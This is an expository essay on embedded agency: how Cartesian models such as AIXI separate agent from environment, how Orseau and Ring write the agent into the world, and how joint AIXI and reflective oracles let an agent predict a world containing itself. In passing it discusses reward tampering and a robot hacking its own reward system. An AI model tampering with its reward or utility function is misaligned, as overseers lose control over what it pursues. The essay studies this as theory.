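# Modelling an agent that is part of its environment and whose preferences and internal state change

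## What does the standard model of an agent assume about the world and about itself?

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions for their expected results, such as a person, a firm, a chess program or a robot. The usual mathematical models separate the agent from its environment and connect the two only through the agent's actions and perceptions. These are called Cartesian models, after René Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate substances. Every physical agent, however, is part of its environment. Its memory, decision process and preferences are held in nerve tissue or computer hardware, which can be altered by heat, injury, drugs, other people and the agent itself. Such an agent is called an embedded agent. Researchers in universal artificial intelligence (the mathematics of agents that learn to act well in any computable environment),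 economics, philosophy and the younger field of agent foundations have each tried to model embedded agents, mostly by changing one part of the Cartesian model.

### The interaction loop

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) sets out the Cartesian model in a form general enough to cover the usual models of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. At each time step t, the agent performs an action aₜ and the environment returns a percept eₜ. The percept is everything the agent receives at that step, such as a camera image, a line of text or a position on a chessboard, sometimes with a reward attached. The history h is the record of all actions and percepts so far, a₁e₁a₂e₂…aₜeₜ.

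Three more objects complete the definition of the agent. Its policy π gives the next action for every possible history, including histories that will never occur. Its belief ρ gives the probability of each possible next percept for every history and next action. Its utility function u gives each history a number between 0 and 1, higher for histories the agent prefers.

The loop can run forever, so the model gives later utilities less weight to keep their total finite. The total is u after step one, plus γ times u after step two, plus γ² times u after step three, and so on, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, the eleventh step counts for about a third as much as the first, and no history can total more than 1/(1 − γ), which is 10.

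The value of following policy π from history h is then:

V(π, h) = E[ u(hae) + γ · V(π, hae) ], where a = π(h) and ρ gives the probabilities of e.

Here hae is the history h with one more action and percept added, and E is the average over the possible percepts. The value of a policy is the expected utility of the next step plus the discounted value of continuing with the same policy. Applying the equation repeatedly to its own last term gives the whole discounted sum. Suppose an agent can have utility 0.6 now and nothing later, or nothing now and a 90% chance of utility 1 at the next step. If γ is 0.9, the second plan has value 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81, so the agent waits. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value for any history.

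In reinforcement learning, the percept contains a reward, and u returns the latest one. Everitt and colleagues use the wider notion of a utility function because it can also depend on the agent's past actions.

### AIXI, the idealised case

An agent in this loop can act only as well as its beliefs about the environment allow. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is the best-known proposal for what an agent should believe at the start, when it knows nothing about its environment. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) explains that AIXI treats every computable environment as a computer program that takes in actions and outputs percepts. A program n bits long starts with weight 2⁻ⁿ, so a 10-bit program gets about a thousandth and a 20-bit program about a millionth. AIXI discards any program whose output conflicts with what it has perceived. The remaining programs, still weighted by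 length, jointly give the probability of the next percept. This weighted mixture, called the universal distribution, favours the simpler hypotheses among those that fit the evidence. It also covers random environments, since these are mixtures of deterministic programs. AIXI then considers every sequence of percepts that might occur up to the end of a lifetime of m steps, along with its own best reply to each, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

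Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, define AIXI as the optimal policy in the mixture environment. Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024), in *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call it the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behaviour. Even on its own terms, AIXI is limited in what it can learn. Kim and Lee cite a theorem by Lattimore and Hutter that for every deterministic policy, including AIXI's, there is an environment it might face in which it never gets and stays closer than a quarter of the value scale to the best achievable result. The features that matter for an embedded agent, however, are the assumptions the model makes before any learning starts.

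### What the model fixes in advance

The loop of actions and percepts puts a boundary between the agent and its environment, and nothing else crosses it. The agent's actions change the environment, and those changes affect the agent only through later percepts. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist for this reason and compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches a screen and presses buttons and does not suppose that the game is computing him. Removing AIXI's elaborate model of the world would not remove the boundary. Kim and Lee built an agent, AIQI, that predicts its own future rewards directly and has no model of its environment, but it still acts and perceives through the same two channels. They proved that AIQI can come arbitrarily close to optimal in the long run, provided that its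 hypotheses include the true one.

The model also holds the policy π fixed, but this still allows the agent to learn. A program that learns a game will answer the same board position differently in its thousandth game than in its first. As Everitt and colleagues point out, the program still follows a single policy, because π takes the whole history as its input, and "after losing this way, try something else" is already part of the rule. The assumption excludes events after which the agent no longer follows π. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer. The rover then follows a different rule, and nothing in the loop can represent the switch.

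In the ideal case, the standard model ignores the time and resources that computation takes. AIXI has to weigh every program, which no computer can do. Hutter describes AIXI as only limit-computable, which means a machine could produce a series of guesses that settles on AIXI's choice but could never determine when it had settled. AIXI also keeps its entire history in memory. Wyeth and Hutter add that AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so its hypotheses include no environment that contains AIXI.

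Finally, the standard model assumes that events can change the value the utility function u returns, but not u itself. This holds even in reinforcement learning, where the environment supplies the rewards. The rewards vary, but the agent always prefers more total reward. The value equation uses the same u to evaluate every future step.

Hutter's own thought experiment shows what these assumptions leave out. He imagines AIXI as the brain of a humanoid robot whose reward depends partly on its battery level and the condition of its body, and asks whether it would take "drugs", meaning hack its own reward system. He answers that it probably would not, because the robot would die and its long-term reward would be small. That is a sensible guess about a robot, but in the simple formula the lifetime m is a constant. A robot that wrecks itself at step two still has m − 2 actions to choose, and it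 can represent its death only as a long run of poor percepts.

### Agents inside their environment

In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant illustrate the contrast with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Emmy plays real life, and she is part of it. Demski and Garrabrant name four complications in her position.

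- She has no well-defined input and output channels. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) treats an embodied agent's sensors, policy and actuators as a subset of the environment's state, and describes a simulated agent that must find some resource to keep its eyesight sharp. What such an agent can perceive depends on what has happened to it. Copies blur the channels further. If another agent somewhere runs the same decision procedure on the same experiences, it is unclear whether Emmy's choice controls one body or two.
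- She is smaller than her environment, so she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. AIXI's way of learning, which strikes out false hypotheses until the true one dominates, has nothing to converge on if the true one does not fit in her head. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, observe that in ordinary reinforcement learning one can always enlarge the agent until it outgrows a given environment. An agent that its environment computes can never do so.
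- She can reason about herself and improve herself. She then has to ask whether an improved Emmy would still pursue what she pursues now (Everitt and colleagues proved that one kind of agent would). She may also care about her own insides. *Values*, a reference page on agent foundations, gives pain as the plain case: people have preferences about it, and it is an internal state, so a model of the world that leaves out the agent leaves out something the agent minds about.
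- She consists of the same sort of parts as everything else. Alexei can treat himself as an indivisible atom. Emmy's parts can break, and they can work against one another.

The four overlap, as Demski and Garrabrant stress. Emmy can improve herself only because she has parts to rearrange, and the world has room for copies of her because it is much larger than she is. Their survey is informal and proves no general theorem about agents like Emmy. Its strongest point is that the standard definitions stop making sense for her, which is worse than leading her to bad choices. "Choose the action with the highest value" assumes a function from actions to outcomes. Alexei has one, since the game turns button presses into pictures. Emmy has only a world in which she will take one action, and that action is itself a fact about the world.

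The last two of the four complications imply that Emmy's preferences can change, though none of the four is explicitly about preference change. If her goals are stored in some part of her, anything that can rearrange that part can change her goals, whether or not anyone intends it.

### Three things called "state"

Writers on agents use "state" to mean at least three different things, and arguments about changing preferences quickly go wrong when people confuse these meanings.

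The state of the world is the way things are outside the agent's head. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, an environment has a set of states, a rule that gives the next state from the current one and the agent's action, and a filter that determines what the agent perceives of the state. The agent may miss part of the state, as when a train has left the station but a traveller in the café has not heard it go.

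The agent's memory and beliefs make up its own state, which is distinct from the environment's state. The general loop does not need to represent them separately, because the policy takes the whole history as input. A real agent has finite storage, so it must keep a summary of that history. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) divides the summary into an algorithmic part (data saved for later calculations), a situational part (where the agent now stands) and an epistemic part (what it knows about the environment). The traveller's belief that the train is still at the platform is part of her state in this sense.

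Her wish to reach the coast belongs to her preference state, written θ, rather than to either of these. θ determines how she evaluates outcomes at a given time. The threefold division in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* does not include a preference state. In that paper, a designer builds the agent with respect to a reward function, which is not part of what the agent carries and updates. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (2023) instead counts everything about an agent as its state, including its parameters, memory and update rules. This is the right account of an agent's internal state, but it does not identify which parts hold the preferences.

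*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the letter θ, which it separates from the state of the world, s. In that paper, θ includes anything that affects a person's evaluations, such as beliefs and emotions. A narrower θ, which excludes beliefs and represents them separately as ρ, has the great advantage of distinguishing a change in what someone believes about the facts from a change in what they want.

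### Learning a fact and changing what one wants

The traveller prefers the train to the bus because the train is faster. When she hears that the train line has closed, she prefers the bus. Her choice has changed, but she still wants to arrive early. In the notation of the loop, her history has grown by one percept and the probabilities that ρ assigns have changed, so the bus now has the higher expected utility under the same u. The standard model handles this kind of change easily.

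Dietrich and List (2011), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, argue that standard rational choice theory holds an agent's preferences over final outcomes fixed and attributes every change in its other preferences to new information. Their counterexample is a capitalist businessman who survives a plane crash and decides to devote his life to charity. He may have learnt something from the crash, about aircraft or about his own mortality, but Dietrich and List find it unsatisfactory to explain his decision by such information alone. He seems to value different things for their own sake after the crash. This is a fundamental preference change, in which θ changes and so does the utility function.

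News can cause a fundamental change, so the presence of news does not show which kind of change has occurred. A better test is whether the old fundamental preferences and the new facts are together enough to produce the new choice. They are for the traveller but not, on the natural reading, for the businessman, since a man who wanted only profit has no reason to give it away when he learns that life is short. Dietrich and List also note that considerations can stop influencing a person who still has all the facts, whereas learning only adds to what a person knows.

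These arguments rely on our intuitions about the cases, and a defender of fixed preferences can reply that the businessman had always wanted a meaningful life and was only wrong about where to find it. Defenders can nearly always give a reply of this kind. But it requires attributing to him a preference that he never showed and would have denied, and the main reason to do so is to keep the assumption that preferences are fixed.

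### The dial robot

A small example shows the difficulty without guesswork about human motives. A robot works for five days, and each day it does exactly one of three things: make tea, make coffee, or turn a dial. The dial starts at T, and each turn switches it between T and C. The robot's preference state θ is the dial's position. The worth of a day, judged by the setting in force that day, is as follows.

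| What the robot does that day | Dial at T | Dial at C |
|---|---|---|
| Makes tea | 1 | 0 |
| Makes coffee | 0 | 2 |
| Turns the dial | 0 | 0 |

Nothing in the example is random or hidden. The robot knows the table, and every action succeeds. A plan is a list of five actions, so there are 3⁵ = 243 possible plans. The total value is a sum over five days, so it is finite without discounting. A day spent turning the dial is worth 0 at either position, so it doesn't matter whether the old or new setting is used to score that day.

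*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) has an earlier example similar to the dial. An agent moves on a board of squares with rocks and diamonds, and its moves can change the reward function, which is itself part of the board. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) writes the reward in such a world as R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Sₜ is the state of the world and Θₜ is the current setting of the reward function. The robot's utilities can be written in the same form, as u(tea; T) = 1 and u(coffee; C) = 2. But the robot's dial has no correct position, whereas the board has a correct reward function, because its designer intended the agent to gather diamonds, and so a change to that function can count as tampering.

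The Cartesian model cannot represent this dial. If the dial were on the agent's side of the boundary, the robot could never turn it, because actions affect only the environment. If it were on the environment's side, the robot could turn it, but the dial could affect the robot only through percepts. The robot would read the dial's position as it might read a thermometer, and would go on scoring its days as before. The value equation cannot represent the dial either. It uses the same function u to score the next step and every later step, but once the dial can turn there are two candidates, u(·; T) and u(·; C), and the equation has no term that selects between them.

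A modeller can put the dial back into the model by writing a single, larger utility function over drinks and dial positions together. The table does not specify how much a robot with its dial at T values a coffee day later in the week with the dial at C, so the modeller has to decide. The value could be 2, because the robot will want coffee by then, or 0, because it wants tea now.

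## How can an agent be written into the world it acts on?

The dial fits on neither side of the boundary between agent and environment, so one remedy is to remove the boundary. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) does this in three stages. It starts with an agent that rewrites itself, then lets the environment rewrite the agent, and finally has the environment run it. The value equation loses terms along the way and ends up with only a sequence of agent states, the probabilities of such sequences, and a weighted utility function that scores them.

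### An agent that rewrites itself

Orseau and Ring combined two earlier ideas. The first, Shane Legg's measure of intelligence, is derived from AIXI and scores every agent by its expected total reward across all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. AIXI gets the highest score, but an agent built to that specification would compute forever and never act. The second, Stuart Russell's "bounded optimality", defines the optimal agent as the best program for a given machine. The program runs for a short time at each step, perhaps a hundredth of a second, and the machine takes a default action if the program has no answer ready. Orseau and Ring also let the program replace itself.

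In their version, the policy πₜ takes in the latest percept and outputs a pair: an action a, and the policy πₜ₊₁ that the agent will use at the next step. It has to finish within τ steps of computation and ℓ bits of memory. Its value after history h is:

V(πₜ, h) = Σ πₜ(a, πₜ₊₁ | eₜ₋₁) · Σ ρ(e | ha) · [ γₜ u(hae) + V(πₜ₊₁, hae) ]

The first sum runs over every pair the policy might output, since policies may now act at random. The second runs over every percept that might follow. The weights γₜ replace the powers of γ and add up to 1. The important change is that the last term uses πₜ₊₁ instead of the unchanging π of the Cartesian equation.

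The symbol π also has a new meaning. The policy now receives one percept at a time instead of the whole history, so the agent can remember a percept only by writing it into the next policy. For example, the next policy might be the old one with the latest percept stored in it. So πₜ is the agent's entire internal state at step t, including both its program and its memory.

If the robot's dial is part of that state, the robot can turn it by outputting a next policy with the dial at C. Nobody else can see or turn the dial, because at this stage ρ depends on the agent's past actions and percepts but not on its policies.

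### An agent that the world can rewrite

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, had already considered environments that can read and write an agent's program, which makes the agent mortal. The space-embedded agent extends this to its memory as well. At each step the agent outputs an ordinary action and a proposed next policy, π′ₜ₊₁. The environment returns an ordinary percept and the actual next policy, πₜ₊₁. In the equation, πₜ₊₁ moves from the first sum to the second:

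V(πₜ, h) = Σ πₜ(a, π′ₜ₊₁ | eₜ₋₁) · Σ ρ(e, πₜ₊₁ | h a π′ₜ₊₁) · [ γₜ u(h′) + V(πₜ₊₁, h′) ]

Here h′ is the history with that step's action, proposal, percept and actual policy added. For the moment there are no limits on time or memory.

The proposal often goes through unchanged, but it need not. The robot may propose a state with its dial at C, but if the dial sticks, it will start the next day still at T. A falling rock may leave it with a policy that never does anything again, which is a much better account of death than a long run of poor percepts. The agent can also predict changes to itself, such as engineers giving it new sensors next week. AIXI cannot do this even in principle. Nor can the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement. Orseau and Ring acknowledge that outsiders could submit new code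 to a Gödel machine with a proof attached, but the machine would still have to check and accept it.

Once the environment writes the agent's next state, two of the symbols are unnecessary. The environment can write the percept straight into πₜ₊₁. The action can be part of the proposal, since the environment reads the proposal anyway, and a command to the robot's arm is just a few more bits. Without a and e, the equation becomes:

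V(πₜ, h) = Σ πₜ(π′ₜ₊₁) · Σ ρ(πₜ₊₁ | h π′ₜ₊₁) · [ γₜ u(h π′ₜ₊₁ πₜ₊₁) + V(πₜ₊₁, h π′ₜ₊₁ πₜ₊₁) ]

The history h is now an alternating list of actual states and proposals, up to and including πₜ.

### Why no agent is best everywhere

An environment that can read the agent's code can also make rewards depend on that code. For any reward-seeking agent π, Orseau and Ring describe an environment that at every step gives π a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. Therefore, no reward-seeking agent can do at least as well in the long run as every other agent in all environments.

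A Cartesian environment could not withhold reward from π alone, because it must treat two agents alike if they behave alike. An environment with access to the agent's code can recognise π and withhold reward however π behaves. It can continue to do so after the agent has rewritten itself, if it keeps a record of π₁. Lattimore and Hutter's theorem already showed that every deterministic policy falls short in some environment, but there a different choice of actions would have done better, whereas here no actions would earn π any reward.

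It is just as easy to define the opposite environment, which rewards only π. The result therefore shows that a ranking of agents has to depend on the probabilities of the different environments, which come from ρ. It does not show that any particular agent is bad.

Orseau and Ring found a related effect in a companion paper on agents whose memory the environment can alter. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, describes their example, in which every deterministic reward-seeking agent always receives a reward of 0, while an agent that picks at random among n actions has an expected reward of 1/n. Hibbard compares this to matching pennies, where a predictable player loses every round and a player who tosses the coin wins half of them.

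### An agent that the world computes

The space-embedded agent's program still runs outside the world, on a separate machine of unlimited power that returns the output at once. The world can edit the agent, but the agent's computation uses none of the world's time or resources. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) illustrates what this leaves out with a game called Heating Up. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize, for a reward of 1, or crack the box open and take all ten, for a reward of 10, but cracking the box requires a very long calculation. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. The reward therefore depends on how much the agent computes as well as on what it does. The space-embedded model can't capture this, because its separate machine gives off no heat inside the world.

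In the third stage, Orseau and Ring have the environment run the program. The term πₜ(π′ₜ₊₁) was the probability that the agent's program outputs a given proposal. In its place they put ρ′(π′ₜ₊₁ | h), the probability that the environment produces that proposal by running the program it finds at the end of h:

V(h) = Σ ρ′(π′ₜ₊₁ | h) · Σ ρ(πₜ₊₁ | h π′ₜ₊₁) · [ γₜ u(h π′ₜ₊₁ πₜ₊₁) + V(h π′ₜ₊₁ πₜ₊₁) ]

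Both probabilities now describe the environment, so there is no reason to keep the proposal and the outcome apart. Orseau and Ring merge them into a single step, call the result πₜ, and reach the final form:

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [ γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ) ]

The sum runs over every possible next state. The optimal agent is the initial program π₁ of at most ℓ bits that maximizes V(π₁).

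No time limit τ is needed, because the environment determines how much computing happens between one state and the next. The length limit ℓ is needed only for π₁, because when the programmers know nothing about the environment, a longer program can always prepare for more possibilities, and the best one might be infinitely long. After the first step, the agent grows or shrinks as the environment allows.

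The biggest loss is that the policy is no longer a function. Because πₜ is now an item in a list, one can no longer ask what would have happened if π had returned a different action. Like the position of a rock, πₜ is one more fact on which the probabilities of what happens next depend. Orseau and Ring suggest picturing the world as a Turing machine (an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes) with a tape for the agent. The machine uses this tape like any other part of its working memory, and no special interface connects the agent to the rest.

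### A heart in a grid of cells

Their worked example takes place in a cellular automaton such as Conway's Game of Life. Life is an endless grid of cells, each live or dead. A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live, a dead cell with exactly three becomes live, and every other cell is dead at the next step. Patterns in the grid can carry out any computation. The first program π₁ is the starting arrangement of a square of cells, so a limit of 10,000 bits allows a square 100 cells wide. The cells outside the square can start in any arrangement.

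Some pattern inside the square is the agent's "heart". The utility is 1 at each step while the heart survives and 0 otherwise. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, are a danger to the heart because they can wreck what they hit.

Suppose the heart is a block of four live cells, two by two. Left alone, it lasts forever because each cell has three live neighbours, but a glider on the right course will destroy it. A better π₁ surrounds the block with "eaters", seven-cell patterns that absorb gliders arriving along certain lines and then regain their shape. The rules of Life are deterministic, so the probabilities in ρ reflect only ignorance about the cells outside the square. Suppose the chance of destruction at each step is 10% for the bare block and 1% for the guarded one, and the weights γₜ start at 0.1 and shrink by a tenth at each step. The heart then survives t steps with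 probability 0.9ᵗ in the bare block and 0.99ᵗ in the guarded one. The weighted sums of these probabilities are about 0.47 and 0.91, so the guarded square is the better first program.

A larger square has room for more elaborate defences, such as detectors, a mechanism that predicts where the next glider will come from, or machinery that moves the heart. The heart may then leave its original cells, and the boundary between agent and surroundings may become unclear, so πₜ is really whatever part of the world u evaluates. Orseau and Ring think that, given enough bits, the agent may need to learn and react intelligently. That is plausible, but the definition does not favour an intelligent agent over a wall that protects the heart equally well.

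### What has become of the agent's preferences?

No part of the guarded square represents the heart's survival. The eaters absorb gliders because of their shape, and would do the same if u rewarded the heart's destruction. Orseau and Ring point out that the utility function and the weights γₜ are critical to which first program is best, but that program need not represent them. Their model puts the agent's memory, program and computation inside the world but leaves its evaluation outside.

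The same thing happens to the dial robot. Its dial is now a few bits of πₜ, so the model can represent the dial turning, but the dial does not determine u. If u scores each day by the setting in force that day, the best program turns the dial on the first day and makes coffee on the other four, for a total of 0 + 4 × 2 = 8 without discounting. If u scores every day by setting T, the best program makes tea for five days, for a total of 5. Someone has to choose u before either program can be called the best. The coffee program can also be a fixed list of five actions that never reads the dial. The robot's preference state θ then has no effect on its actions, and the equation treats those bits like any others.

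Choice also moves outside the agent. The environment computes what the agent does at each later step from the agent's bits, and the definition maximises only over the first program, π₁. Orseau and Ring conclude that genuine choice belongs to whatever fixes that program before the interaction starts, such as the programmers. They add that the programmers are also part of the environment, so the agent is ultimately a product of the world's initial conditions. This is awkward for the model because its central definition is about choosing π₁, yet the model treats that choice as another event described by ρ.

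Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, apply the programmers' problem to the AI itself. An AI choosing its next version is in much the same position as the people who wrote the first one. AIXI assumes that its later selves will maximise expected utility. An agent in Orseau and Ring's world would have to treat its later versions as an ordinary part of the environment and convince itself that they will behave well. If it held its own copy of a utility function for this purpose, it would have preferences in the usual sense, but these could still differ from the u used to judge it in the model. For example, a program built to count gliders might protect the heart very well because it needs the heart to keep counting.

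Leuenberger (2014), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, tries to put the utility inside the agent. In this model, πₜ is the state of a whole human brain, detailed enough to include its pleasure and suffering at time t, and the utility is the pleasure minus the suffering. The utility therefore depends only on the current state, u(πₜ), rather than on the whole sequence. Although the state being scored is now part of the agent, the theorist still supplies the rule that turns it into a number, and Leuenberger doesn't define that rule any further. The proposal also fits only preferences about one's own experience. A mother who wants her son to be safe, not just to feel sure that he is, cares about something outside her brain.

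### Does the model assume too little?

Wyeth and Hutter grant that the final model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness. Their objection is that it assumes so little that they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence. (They think better of a version of AIXI that can consult a "reflective oracle", an idealised device for reasoning about machines like itself.)

Much of the difficulty is in specifying ρ, which has to give the probability of every next state of the agent from all the earlier ones. That requires something like a physics of the world with the agent in it. Hibbard had already made a similar criticism, arguing that the model's few assumptions let it describe any way of embedding an agent and any course of its evolution, but leave it with no method for computing ρ. Soares adds that ρ must already contain the programmers' beliefs about the world, so the model explains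 little about how an agent could learn about the world from inside. Orseau and Ring admit that they greatly lack insight into ρ. They suggest using a universal distribution like AIXI's, biased by whatever the programmers know, and Leuenberger does something close to this with sequences of brain states. This defines ρ but leaves it uncomputable, and almost all the programs the distribution covers produce nothing resembling a mind.

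Cole Wyeth's essay *What Makes a Theory of Intelligence Useful* gives fuller reasons. Wyeth wants a theory whose answers do not depend on arbitrary details of its definitions. AIXI's method of prediction meets this standard well, because the choice of reference computer soon stops mattering as evidence comes in. But the best setting of the bits on a tape probably depends on the machine that reads the tape, and the best agent for Life would probably be different again. Wyeth also wants a theory that lets an agent make up for a poor start by learning. But the program that does best on average over all worlds may not work in ours at all, just as a program written for one operating system may not run on another. Finally, a useful theory should lead to practical algorithms, and Wyeth knows of none that Orseau and Ring's model has inspired. The closest is evolutionary search inside a physics simulator,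 which has fallen well behind other methods.

Wyeth's earlier essay, *Action Theory Is Not Policy Theory Is Not Agent Theory*, raises a problem for any measure of intelligence built this way. The best thing to build may not be intelligent. For example, if a flood is coming, the best thing to build may be a boat. The block with its ring of eaters is another example.

The objection succeeds by the standard Orseau and Ring set themselves, since they were looking for an equation whose solution could run on a computer. If they had aimed only to define a target, a defender could answer that a definition can be correct without showing how to meet it, and that AIXI is not computable either.

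It has less force against the model as a framework to which others can add assumptions. Lewandowski and colleagues use a narrower model of the same kind. Its environment can run any program and is also local, meaning that each cell's next value depends only on nearby cells, as in Life. The next state of a finite patch of cells then depends only on the patch and the cells around its edge. If those surrounding cells are exactly the ones that the patch reads as input, the patch is equivalent to an agent with a memory, acting on an environment that it perceives only in part. This is the same interaction loop that the Cartesian model assumes for every agent, but Lewandowski and colleagues prove that it holds for certain patches. They also prove that any such agent has a finite capacity, so it cannot produce some sequences of inputs and outputs.

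They also developed an algorithm based on an agent's "interactivity", which is high when its future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past. They compared the errors of a predictor that kept learning with those of a frozen one, and trained networks to behave in ways that made the difference large. Deep networks with only linear layers sustained interactivity, and deeper ones did so better, while networks with a common type of nonlinear unit collapsed. The researchers still imposed the goal of interactivity from outside the agent. But the results are decent evidence that a model with the agent inside the world can support theorems and experiments once someone specifies the kind of world.

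Fallenstein and Soares instead added the assumption that the agent changes itself only if it can prove that the change is at least as good as a default action. If it trusts whatever its successors can prove, it may put off an important task forever, with each version relying on a later one to do it. If it trusts only standard mathematics, it cannot approve even changes that are obviously safe. Orseau and Ring's definition avoids the issue by ranking initial programs by what the world does with them, whether or not those programs can reason about themselves. Someone outside the world who already has ρ can use this ranking, but an agent inside has to form its own beliefs about a world that includes it.

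## How can an agent predict a world that contains itself?

An agent that learns by Bayesian updating can count on good predictions if the truth is among its hypotheses. Suppose its belief ρ is a weighted mixture of hypotheses, and the true one, μ, has weight w. Then ρ gives every history h at least w times the probability that μ gives it:

ρ(h) ≥ w · μ(h)

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that the forecasts of such a mixture converge to the true probabilities. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) adds that the total error over all time is at most proportional to log(1/w). Under AIXI's weights, log(1/w) is the length of the true program, so doubling that length doubles the bound. These results hold even if the world's behaviour changes over time, as long as some hypothesis covers the change. Game theorists call this requirement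 a "grain of truth", after work by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer on players who learn to predict each other.

None of AIXI's hypotheses describes a world that contains AIXI, because AIXI is harder to compute than any of them. AIXI therefore has no "grain of truth" about such a world. Adding AIXI's policy to the list of hypotheses does not help. Meulemans and colleagues explain why using two players who each try to include the other's policy in their list. Adding a policy changes a player's beliefs and therefore their best policy, which may then be missing from the other player's list.

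### Joint AIXI

Ordinary AIXI treats its actions as inputs and predicts only percepts. Wyeth and Hutter studied the most direct alternative, which they call joint AIXI. It applies one universal distribution to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, a₁e₁a₂e₂…, so the same programs must predict both. To evaluate an action, joint AIXI takes the probability of each percept given the history and that action, then plans ahead much as AIXI does. Researchers had usually assumed that this approach would fail, but Wyeth and Hutter found no detailed analysis of it.

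The change affects what the agent learns from its own actions. Suppose the robot gives equal weight to two hypotheses. In one, it makes tea with probability 0.9 and the kettle works. In the other, it makes tea with probability 0.1 and the kettle is broken. If the robot chooses tea, joint AIXI raises the weight of the first hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.9 before the robot touches the kettle. AIXI would leave both weights at 0.5 until it saw whether the water boiled. Joint AIXI therefore follows a form of evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that is the best evidence of a good outcome, while AIXI follows causal decision theory, which recommends the action with the best effects.

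Wyeth and Hutter tested joint AIXI on the simplest environment they could define. The agent outputs 0 or 1, and the environment returns the same digit as the reward. A person would notice the pattern within a few steps. They used an earlier theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane to prove that, for some infinite sequences of actions, joint AIXI's distribution never learns that the reward equals the action.

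The proof compares the probabilities that the two distributions give to a whole run of correct rewards. Each probability is the product of the distribution's forecasts at each step. AIXI's product stays above a fixed positive number, because the copying program is one of its hypotheses and is right every time. If that program starts with a weight of 1/1000, the product never falls below 1/1000, so AIXI's errors must shrink to zero. For joint AIXI's distribution, the product falls to zero on a bad sequence. This would happen, for example, if it gave the correct reward a probability of only 0.9 at infinitely many steps. After 10 such steps the product would be at most 0.35, and after 100 at most about 0.00003.

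No program can generate a bad sequence, because if one could, a single program could print both the actions and the copied rewards. That program would have some weight in the joint distribution, so the usual guarantee would apply. The theorem therefore needs an adversary who chooses the actions to defeat the predictor. Wyeth and Hutter consider this worst case because joint AIXI's own actions also come from outside its hypotheses, and they could not find a useful guarantee about those actions. But in this environment the best action is always 1. If joint AIXI settled on that action, its history from then on would be all 1s, which is easy to predict.

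Wyeth and Hutter's positive result depends on a correction to the universal distribution. Some programs stop, or run forever without printing anything more, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1. The usual correction divides each probability by their sum, so that 0.6 and 0.2 become 0.75 and 0.25. With this correction, they proved that the joint distribution learns any deterministic environment that a program can compute. Whatever actions the agent takes, the probability of the correct next percept approaches 1. They doubt that the result extends to environments that involve chance, but this is an open problem.

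Neither theorem establishes how well joint AIXI would act. The negative result relies on actions that joint AIXI might never take, and the positive one covers only the percepts that follow the actions it does take. An agent can predict those percepts perfectly and still be wrong about what would follow an action it avoids. Both theorems concern only percepts, so there is still no guarantee that joint AIXI can predict its own actions.

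Wyeth and Hutter mention a variant in which hypotheses gain or lose weight only according to how well they predict percepts. The mixture gives every sequence of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI's distribution gives it, so the copying environment can't make it fail. They describe this variant as giving some weight to both causal and evidential reasoning, while judging them by causal standards.

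### Putting the agent among its own hypotheses

A more thorough repair enlarges the class of hypotheses until it includes the agent. Reflective oracles, introduced by Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano in 2015, make this possible. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. Programs can query a reflective oracle about other programs that use the same oracle. Each query asks whether a program M, given input x, outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

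The random answers avoid a paradox. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether its own output will be 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always gave the same answer, that answer would be wrong. But if the oracle tosses a fair coin, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, the only case in which a random answer is allowed. A machine can still find any probability to any desired precision by querying about 1/2, then about 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Ten queries narrow it down to within a thousandth.

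A machine with this oracle can also find out which of two actions has the higher value, and choose at random if they tie. So if AIXI's hypotheses are all the machines that use the oracle, AIXI is one of its own hypotheses. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, used this to solve Kalai and Lehrer's problem by constructing a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best strategy for any player with reasonable beliefs about the class.

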